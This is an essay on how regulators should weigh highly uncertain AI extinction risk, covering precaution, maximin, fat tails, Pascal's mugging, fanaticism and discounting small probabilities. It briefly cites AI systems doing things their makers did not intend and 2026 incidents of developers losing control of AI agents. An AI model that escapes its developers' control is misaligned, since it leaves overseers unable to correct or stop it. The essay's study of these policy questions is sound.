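Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in an essay that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, in the discussion of the essay on their website, then called AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty also weakens their own argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

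Past data don't support sceptics any more than they support people who are worried. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, goes further and defends the estimates. Tokson thinks forecasters can break extinction into parts that have precedents, estimate the probability of each part, and multiply the probabilities. AI already outperforms people in many narrow fields, AI systems have often done things their makers didn't intend, and humans and invasive animals have wiped out many less capable species.

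These precedents show that the danger is more than fantasy, but they don't supply the probabilities to multiply, and Carlsmith's six steps show that the result depends heavily on those probabilities. Two people could accept all of Tokson's examples and still reach estimates that differ a hundredfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of double standards by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, and it would allow a government to leave AI unrestricted without knowing the risk, but it does not show that the risk is low. Someone who ranks dangers by expected harm, as Cristianini does, needs a probability for extinction. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can say how likely extinction is, "very improbable" is as unsupported as 10%.

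### Knight's distinction

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk because it can calculate the odds of every bet, while someone starting an unusual business faces uncertainty because neither calculation nor past cases can give the odds of success. "Deep uncertainty" is a later term for situations in which nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.

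*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes a way to report what experts don't know. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If you judge by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have seen a star on only one of the six sides, which he calls a "belief" of 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, and the gap between belief and plausibility represents ignorance.

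An expert on AI could likewise give three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe ($C$), the strength of the evidence against it ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). The usual probability is then $C/(C+N)$. In one study, a group of worried forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. A worried forecaster who reports 25% could be claiming to know a great deal ($C = 0.25$, $N = 0.75$) or almost nothing ($C = 0.001$, $N = 0.003$). Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

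The questions are easy to ask, and the answers would clarify what people are arguing about. The answers would still be personal judgments, as he admits, and they wouldn't settle what a regulator should do when belief is close to zero and plausibility is close to one, which may be the situation with AI.

### Precaution in EU law

EU law has a principle for acting without reliable probabilities, called the precautionary principle. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases environmental policy on it, and the EU courts have extended it to public health and other fields. The treaty doesn't define the principle, but the Commission said in guidance from 2000 that precautionary measures should be proportionate, be consistent with similar measures, take account of costs and benefits, and change as scientists learn more.

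A dispute over animal feed shows what evidence the principle requires. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because it might help bacteria that infect people become resistant. Its manufacturer, Pfizer, sued, arguing that nobody had proved the danger. In 2002 the court upheld the ban. The judges held that authorities may act before harm has happened, but not on the basis of a purely hypothetical risk that has no scientific support.

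By that test, AI that could help people build weapons or break into computers is a fairly easy case, because researchers can check for those abilities. Extinction caused by AI acting alone is a harder case. If Thorstad is right, much of the argument for that risk is conjecture, though the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that developers can lose control of AI agents on a small scale. An EU regulator who followed the principle could probably justify safety tests, incident reports and regular reviews, but a general halt to development would be much harder to defend as proportionate.

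### Planning for the worst case

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that they forbid everything, because doing nothing carries risks and so does every regulation. He kept a narrower version for catastrophes. Where regulators can't assign probabilities and one possible outcome is catastrophic, they may choose the policy that rules out the worst case, provided that it doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers.

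Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Tokson recommends it for AI and, in support, says that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the AI Impacts survey, only one wording of the question produced such a majority, and it was narrow. But maximin ignores probabilities, so applying it doesn't require this figure. The table shows how it works, using invented net benefits in billions of euros.

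| Policy | If advanced AI is safe | If advanced AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | +100 | −10,000 |
| Safety tests before release | +95 | −2,000 |
| Halt development | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the halt because its worst result is zero. It would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which is why Sunstein attaches conditions to its use. A regulator who has a probability and maximises expected benefit would instead prefer tests to no rules if the chance of danger is above about 0.06%, and a halt to tests only if it is above about 4.5%. A regulator who puts the chance at 0.4% and one who puts it at 3% would therefore both choose tests.

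The result changes again if a halt is not safe. Suppose stopping work in Europe and America moves it to a country with fewer safeguards, so that the worst case of a halt is a loss of €3,000 billion. Under maximin, the tests are then the best choice. Much of the practical disagreement about halting AI is about how bad the worst case of a halt would be.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus

Weitzman's dismal theorem, a 2009 result about extreme outcomes, is a reason to take worst cases seriously without ignoring probabilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing €1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing €10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €100 billion, and so on without end. Each possibility adds €100 million to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Economists call such a distribution "fat-tailed" because the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as the losses grow.

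In his work on climate change, Weitzman asked how much people should give up today for one more unit of consumption in the future. The poorer they might become, the more that unit is worth. Let $Y$ be the logarithm of the ratio of future to present consumption, and let $\eta$ measure how averse people are to risk. The value of the extra unit is proportional to the average of $e^{-\eta Y}$ over all possible futures. If $Y$ follows a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average is $e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is finite. But people have to estimate the variance of an unprecedented future from limited data, and this fattens the tail, so the probability of a very negative $Y$ falls only as a power of its size while $e^{-\eta Y}$ grows exponentially. The average is therefore infinite, and people should apparently sacrifice almost everything today.

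William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this depends on special assumptions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if ruin were infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. If the possible loss has a limit, the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus added that societies can learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

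Nordhaus's first point applies to AI. If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, the loss is finite, and anyone who has a probability can multiply the two to get the expected harm. Weitzman accepted that one could set a limit on the loss, but pointed out that the answer would then depend on the limit. Nordhaus's second point is less reassuring for AI than for the climate. The climate changes over decades, but people might have little time to learn from a failure of very capable AI.

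A regulator persuaded by Weitzman would focus mainly on how bad the worst outcomes could get and look for ways to prevent them, such as a reliable shutdown mechanism. One persuaded by Nordhaus would do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, monitor the evidence, and tighten the rules if the risk looked worse.

### When precaution does harm

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity and later the rest, which reduced the risk of a rare and frightening kind of accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imports made up most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from coal, a more common danger, shortened people's lives.

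Precaution with AI could go wrong in a similar way. A rule that delays a medical system that diagnoses better than doctors would harm some patients, and no incident database would record the harm. Restrictions on who may build powerful AI could also leave a few companies or governments in control of it. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power at 18%, so a safety measure could reduce one of the largest risks in the study while increasing another.

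Rules may also move harm elsewhere. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to risk categories by splitting up products, relabelling them or passing the danger to customers. Harm then appears to fall in the regulated field while growing in another. Paz recommends that governments simulate policies before adopting them and revise them afterwards. The argument is mostly theoretical and doesn't estimate how much harm moves, but it is a good reason for regulators to look beyond the products they regulate.

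### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they call this approach resilience. Governments would get better at noticing and withstanding harm from AI, whatever form it takes. They could fund research, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be harmless, since cyberattacks and pandemics also happen without it.

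Resilience also avoids the main drawbacks of a halt, and it doesn't require anyone to settle whether the chance of extinction is 0.4% or 10%. But it works best against harms people can recover from. Better hospitals and backup power stations help after an attack on the electricity grid, but much less after something that kills most people at once, which is the kind of event that those who most fear extinction have in mind.

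AI policy can combine resilience with precaution by treating different kinds of harm differently. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by Chinese and British researchers for the Beijing-based organisation, describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as poorly understood. For frequent harms that spread quickly, it recommends fast response and containment. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before releasing a system, decide in advance which results would be unacceptable, and keep the means to take over from the system or shut it down.

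## Should a tiny chance of an enormous loss decide policy?

Suppose a regulator estimates a one in a billion chance that AI will cause human extinction. If extinction means 8 billion deaths, the expected loss is eight lives, too few to justify neglecting unfair mortgage decisions. But if the loss also includes $10^{16}$ people who would never be born, the expected loss is ten million lives, and extinction becomes the top priority. With enough future people, the same happens at any probability above zero, however small. Critics of existential-risk research often object that a method with this result must be faulty, and they compare it to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

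### Pascal's mugging

The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician. He argued that people should try to believe in God, because even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than anything they would give up. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version without infinite rewards. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ people unless you hand over five dollars. With one fewer arrow, $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$ is already a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number is vastly larger.

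A larger number of victims makes the threat only slightly harder to believe. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, imagines a reasoner who prefers simple hypotheses. If the shortest description of a hypothesis is $K$ bits long, the reasoner gives it a probability of about $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. A few more arrows add only a few bits, while the number of victims grows far faster than $2^K$. The expected number of deaths is therefore enormous, and the reasoner pays. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he worried that somebody might build an AI that reasoned like this.

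*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses smaller numbers. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion ($10^{18}$) extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion ($10^{-16}$) chance that this will happen. The expected gain is therefore $10^{18} \times 10^{-16} = 100$ happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal maximises expected value and sets no limit on how valuable happy days can be, so he hands over the wallet.

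Pascal could resist the mugger's argument by treating bigger promises as less likely to be kept. He does this early in the conversation, when the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the contents of the wallet and Pascal doubts that the man has that much money. But this works only if his probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises grow, and he may have no evidence that justifies such a steep fall.

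A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested another reason not to pay. The stranger might be just as likely to kill people because you paid, so the two possibilities would cancel out. But they cancel only if they are exactly equally likely, and with stakes this large, even a minute difference in probability would determine whether you should pay.

Dylan Balfour's paper *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act affects humanity's survival. This version is closer to the worry about policy, since a lobbyist could make a similar case for almost any law.

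### A chain of bets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing such offers also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose you have a ticket that guarantees one extra year of happy life. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99% chance of ten years, then that one for a ticket with a 98.01% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.99.

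| Exchanges | Prize in happy years | Probability of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 0.90 |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 0.37 |
| 500 | $10^{500}$ | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | $10^{1000}$ | 0.00004 |

Each exchange looks worthwhile because it makes the prize ten times as large for a small extra risk. But anyone who accepts all 1,000 has traded a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the devil makes 50,000 offers, and the person who accepts them all has less than a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of getting anything.

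There are three ways to respond:

1. **Recklessness.** The last ticket really is better than the first. For any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
2. **Timidity.** Somewhere in the chain you should refuse. At that point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
3. **Intransitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

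Nobody can avoid all three. If a large enough prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability of winning, then a series of lottery tickets, each better than the one before, can bring that probability as close to zero as we like. If a ticket is also better than every ticket that comes before it in the series whenever each step is an improvement, the last ticket must be better than the first.

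Few people choose to give up transitivity. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay a cent for each exchange and another cent to return to the first ticket, and could repeat the cycle until they ran out of money.

Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines fanaticism for losses as well as gains. The version for losses, which is the one that concerns a regulator, holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. The chain would start with one certain death, then a 99% chance of ten deaths, and so on. After ten steps it would reach a 90% chance of ten billion deaths, which is more than the world's population.

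A regulator who counts only people now alive is not a fanatic, because the possible loss has a limit. In expected deaths, a 1 in 8 billion chance of extinction is as bad as one certain death, and any smaller chance is less bad. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument for preventing catastrophes rests almost entirely on people now alive, so the fanaticism objection hardly applies to it. Fanaticism becomes a problem for arguments that also count future generations without limiting their number.

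### Accepting fanaticism

A few philosophers accept the conclusion. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy mosquito nets that will certainly save one life or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might allow infinitely many blissful lives if the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in $10^{100}$. The same holds for a finite number of lives, if the number is large enough.

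Wilkinson agrees that this seems wrong but distrusts the intuition, because people are poor judges of small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

Wilkinson mainly argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results. Suppose you prefer a safe option to a long shot with a huge prize. If the total value of everything that ever happens is what matters, past lives count too, such as those in the ancient Indus Valley, and you don't know how good those were. Wilkinson shows that if your uncertainty about the past is wide enough, the long shot has at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total, and a better chance of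 reaching some totals. Almost every theory of choice then favours the long shot. Yet you would also know that if archaeologists told you exactly how good those ancient lives were, you would go back to the safe option, whatever they had found.

This is a real problem for opponents of fanaticism, but it arises only under a very unusual kind of uncertainty, in which extreme values stay fairly likely. Russell argues that the general principles behind it are inconsistent with fanaticism, and that only restricted versions of those principles support it.

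Fanatics also have a problem, which the St Petersburg gamble illustrates. This 18th-century puzzle offers a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. As with Weitzman's endless series of possible losses, the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. A fanatic would therefore be disappointed by any prize and would give it up, plus something extra, for another ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that for every reckless theory there is a gamble of this kind, whether or not the theory uses expected value.

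They also show that fanatics will tend to become obsessed with infinite rewards. They imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build an excellent society for everyone or keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and they will continue until they are completely certain that it will fail.

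Even people who reject fanaticism may find it hard to keep out of their decisions. Suppose you are 99% confident in a moral theory that sets a limit on value and 1% confident in one that doesn't. If you apply expected utility to your uncertainty between the theories, you combine them in a weighted sum:

$$u = \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ measure value according to the two theories, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their weights. If $u_2$ has no upper limit, neither does $u$, however small the weight on $u_2$, so you become a fanatic anyway. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could be a reason not to treat moral uncertainty this way. That seems the better conclusion for a government, whose citizens hold many moral theories and would not want the most extreme one to decide everything.

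### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, suggested this in 1714. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) defends it by arguing that people who maximise expected utility can have a high probability of ending up needlessly poor or close to death.

Monton argues partly from the fact that we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many bets, because wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to win a bet with a one in a quadrillion chance. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their unlikely bets can succeed collectively. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value across a long series of choices.

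Neither reply helps much with extinction. A government would have to make about 100,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, to expect one success. If humanity died out in the meantime, no later decisions could make up for it.

Anyone who ignores small probabilities must say which ones are small enough to ignore. In the 18th century the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. If a law had a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, Buffon's threshold would exclude that chance and Monton's would include it. Nick Smith, another defender of discounting, argued in 2014 that practical rules must tolerate small errors, so anyone who may ignore a probability of zero may also ignore one very close to zero. Wilkinson answers that if this tolerance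 permits ignoring probabilities below some small number, it also permits ignoring those below twice that number, then three times, and eventually all probabilities.

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that the result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose a ministry ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100,000. Its advisers put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 50,000, so the ministry takes it seriously. Then the advisers split the danger into engineered diseases, war and loss of control, each with a chance of 1 in 150,000, and the ministry ignores all three.

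Beckstead and Thomas suggest a fix called tail discounting. The decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, except to break ties. This deals with the ministry's problem, because the three dangers are all at the bad end and their combined probability exceeds the threshold. But strange results remain near the threshold. If the chance of creating $10^{80}$ lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life. And if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize still beats any certain benefit. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Changing the threshold from one situation to another doesn't help.

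*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these problems are manageable. The weight of a probability could shrink smoothly towards zero instead of dropping to it suddenly at the threshold. The decision-maker would also keep a running total of small changes, and so would notice that 1,000 exchanges at 1% each have used up almost the whole chance of winning. The post concedes that it has no good answer for one case, a gamble with two million equally likely outcomes that all differ enormously in value, but expresses doubt that any theory handles it well.

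The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who discount small probabilities, ignoring any chance below a threshold, can be exploited. Suppose your threshold is 1 in 1,000, and you will receive a ticket with a 1 in 600 chance of winning €1 million if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, your chance of winning is 1 in 1,200, so you ignore it and agree to take €1 instead of the ticket if the coin lands heads. It does, and you get the €1. The ticket's chance of winning is now 1 in 600, which is above your threshold, so you pay €101 to get it back. You have the same ticket as if you had refused the exchange, but you are €100 poorer.

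The inconsistency may be a smaller fault than fanaticism for a government, since officials can notice a bad series of trades and stop. The arbitrary threshold is harder to accept, because each side could argue for one that gave the answer it wanted.

### Limits on value and attitudes to risk

Another response is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose the value of $n$ happy years is $n/(n+100)$, which stays below 1 however large $n$ is. In the chain of bets, the expected value rises from 0.01 for the first ticket to 0.951 after four exchanges. A fifth exchange would lower it to 0.950, so you stop with a 96% chance of 10,000 years. The limit prevents both the absurd ending and the mugging.

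But you have then refused to accept a 1% smaller chance of getting 10,000 years in return for making them ten times as long, and you would have refused even for a billion times as long. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings $10^{10}$ happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings $10^{80}$ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If $10^{10}$ years is close enough to the limit, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

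A limit on value also makes the right choice depend on remote events. If total value is already close to its limit because life went well in other galaxies long ago, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty today adds almost nothing. One could apply the limit only to the results of one's own actions, but Beckstead and Thomas mention objections to this too.

They find a limit on how bad things can get especially hard to believe. If there is a maximum to how bad suffering can be, then past some point millions more victims hardly matter. A government that adopted such a limit anyway might set it so that the deaths of everyone alive came close to the maximum. It would then take extinction very seriously but give almost no extra weight to trillions of future people. Many voters might find that reasonable, though philosophers could easily think of cases where it goes wrong.

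Expected value may leave out caution. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which people may give more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. A chance $p$ of a prize $y$, with nothing otherwise, has the value $r(p)\,u(y)$, where $u(y)$ is the utility of the prize and $r$ describes the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use $r(p) = p^2$, which gives a 1/2 chance a weight of 1/4.

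Squaring the probabilities does not stop a tiny chance of an enormous payoff from deciding the choice. The last ticket in the chain has a probability of about 0.00004, which gives a weight of about two in a billion when squared. Multiplied by $10^{1000}$ years, that is still enormous. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that the theory avoids recklessness only if utility has an upper limit.

For losses, caution increases the weight given to a small probability rather than discounting it. Suppose extinction has probability $p$. The same function gives it a weight of $1-(1-p)^2$, which is close to $2p$ when $p$ is small. The cautious regulator therefore treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction as if it were about 2 in 100,000.

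In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that a blanket rule against fanaticism conflicts with very plausible principles, but that people can have preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. On this view, the donor can rationally choose either the mosquito nets or the positronium. If he is right, a legislature can refuse the mugger without first finding a theory that handles every case.

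### Thorstad on the size of the stakes

The argument so far assumes that the possible loss is enormous. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that pessimists about existential risk usually overstate what is at stake. If the risk of extinction is high in every century, humanity is unlikely to last long, so protecting it from this century's dangers adds much less than a billion years to its expected future.

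In his simplest model, every century of human survival has value $v$ and every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} v(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If $r$ is 20%, the future is worth $4v$, the value of four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that to $5v$, a gain of only $v$, because people would face the same 20% risk again in the next century. The gain is $v$ for any value of $r$, so removing one century's risk is worth no more in a more dangerous world.

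The hypothetical €1 billion programme that cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 saved a billion expected lives when the count included $10^{14}$ future people. If each century instead has 8 billion lives and a steady 20% risk of extinction, the programme saves 400,000 expected lives, at €2,500 each. If it also works 100 times less well, it saves 4,000 at €250,000 each, and the cleaner cooking stoves, at €50,000 a life, are again the better choice.

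Existential-risk advocates can reasonably reply that the danger may be temporary. Toby Ord, for example, thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during this period and then falls to 1 in 10,000. The table shows how much removing all of this century's risk would be worth, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts.

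| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 2,000 centuries |
| 10 centuries | About 270 centuries |
| 20 centuries | About 30 centuries |
| 50 centuries | About 1 century |

The stakes are therefore astronomical only if the danger ends fairly soon and the risk then stays very low. That could happen, since one of the largest risks might disappear if people learned to control advanced AI permanently. But advocates need to argue for this lasting drop in risk as well as for a high risk today, and a high risk today does not support the claim that it will later fall. The risk may stay high if people keep inventing dangerous technologies.

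Thorstad's argument is useful because it weakens Pascal's mugging without changing decision theory. But it is incomplete, because even a 1% chance that humanity will soon become safe can restore much of the expected value. In the table's first row, that chance alone would contribute 20 centuries to the expected value. Thorstad's argument also doesn't reduce the expected loss from the deaths of people now alive.

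### "The probability isn't tiny"

Instead of defending fanaticism, most existential-risk advocates reply that the mugging comparison fails because the danger is fairly likely. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked for the chance that humanity will go extinct within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. None gave a figure like one in a sextillion. Their estimates are much higher than the survey medians, but the reply doesn't need such high numbers. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that a risk of 1 in 100, or even a few orders of magnitude lower, is nothing like the mugger's promise. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* adds that people tend to make the comparison only when a conclusion would require them to change something.

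This is a strong answer to Cristianini. A regulator who ignored every 1% risk of disaster would be negligent, and even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is trillions of times greater than the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger. Thorstad would dispute the high estimates, but he doesn't claim that the risk is anywhere near one in a quadrillion. He notes that longtermists, who give priority to the far future, often name AI as this century's largest existential risk. If that risk is smaller than they think, poverty and global health become relatively more important.

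The reply has a gap, however. Pascal's decision depended on the chance that handing over his wallet would make a difference. The corresponding number for a law is the chance that the law prevents a catastrophe, which is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{law averts catastrophe}) = P(\text{catastrophe without it}) \times P(\text{law prevents it} \mid \text{catastrophe without it})$$

Advocates have argued that the chance of extinction is large, but the chance that a particular law would avert it can be anything from zero to one. A law unrelated to the danger, such as one requiring data centres to paint their doors red, would have no chance of averting extinction even if the risk were 50%.

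According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view. The example is spending $1 billion on AI safety for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money could help many people with near certainty. The table shows how far the probability falls from the chance of a catastrophe to the chance that a single donation prevents it, if the first is 5% and a donor's effect is proportional to the donation.

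| What somebody does | Chance that it averts the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A worldwide effort that halves the danger | 1 in 40 |
| A $1 billion programme, as in the example | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $1,000 donation to that programme | 1 in 100 billion |

The reply that "the probability isn't tiny" fails if it refers to the effect of the donor's own contribution. Yudkowsky answers this objection in *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. When a large effort will either succeed or fail, each extra dollar inevitably adds only a very small probability of success, "and this is not Pascal's Wager". He would first ask whether the whole effort has a serious chance of success, then use these small probabilities only to compare projects.

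One should sometimes consider an effort as a whole rather than each person's contribution separately. Suppose an asteroid is going to hit the Earth, and a million people can each pay €10 to raise the chance of deflecting it by one in a million. If everyone pays, the world is safe. If each of them ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000, nobody pays and everyone dies. According to a *Summary* of her paper on the subject, Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

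*Some thoughts on fanaticism* also recommends assessing repeated and collective actions together. One reader objected that this makes sense for your own future choices, but less so for humanity's, because you have very little influence over them. The objection is reasonable for an individual donor, but weaker for a parliament, which sets policy for hundreds of millions of people and can keep to it for decades.

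So the reply holds for large public programmes if somebody can show that they work. A probability of 1 in 100,000 per billion dollars is far larger than the mugger's, and only someone with a threshold as high as Buffon's would ignore it. But nobody can check that estimate, and the law might also do harm. Suppose it has a 3 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing it, perhaps by driving research to places with weaker safeguards. The net benefit is 1 in 100,000, and a modest error in either number could turn it into a net harm. It is therefore reasonable for a lawmaker to ask whether the possible benefits and harms cancel out, although that objection was a poor answer to the mugger.

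The choice also depends on counting future generations more than the reply suggests. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses a figure of about $4,000 for each life saved. At that rate, $1 billion spent on mosquito nets would save 250,000 people, if that much money could be spent equally well. A 1 in 100,000 cut in the chance of extinction saves 80,000 people now alive, in expectation. A government that prefers AI safety at these prices has to give future people some weight or find a programme that works about three times as well.

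### Votes, seat belts and reactors

People often act on small probabilities. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that one vote had on average about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 300 million people by $100 each, a vote for that candidate had an expected value to the country of $500. That is a good reason to spend an hour voting, and few people would call it fanatical.

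However, the votes together are certain to decide who wins, and statisticians can estimate each vote's share from polls and past results. Nobody knows if all AI safety work together will decide whether humanity survives. The comparison with voting shows that a tiny individual share is no objection in itself, but it can't establish that the work as a whole has a substantial effect.

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on existential risk with wearing a seat belt. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seat belt on the journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises two objections. Fanaticism involves giving up a great deal, whereas wearing a seat belt takes almost no sacrifice. Drivers can also reasonably think about a lifetime of journeys, over which the chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. Both objections are right.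 A $1 billion programme needs a much better justification than a seat belt does, even if its chance of success is ten times the risk of dying on the journey.

Nuclear safety is a closer parallel, because governments spend large sums there to prevent rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Britain's nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of an accident that would kill 100 or more people below 1 in 10 million per year at each site. Below that level, it generally sees little point in spending its own time on further checks, although operators must still take any reasonably practicable precautions. The regulator therefore takes very small probabilities seriously but largely stops checking below a threshold, much as defenders of discounting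 recommend.

These limits don't transfer easily to extinction. The British objective allows a 1 in 10 million chance per year of 100 deaths, or 0.00001 expected deaths a year. The chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people would have to be no more than 1 in 800 trillion per year to keep expected deaths that low. No test could show that an AI model met such a standard.

Even for reactors, calculated accident probabilities can be too low. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate set by the American benchmark, although the designs and safety rules differed.

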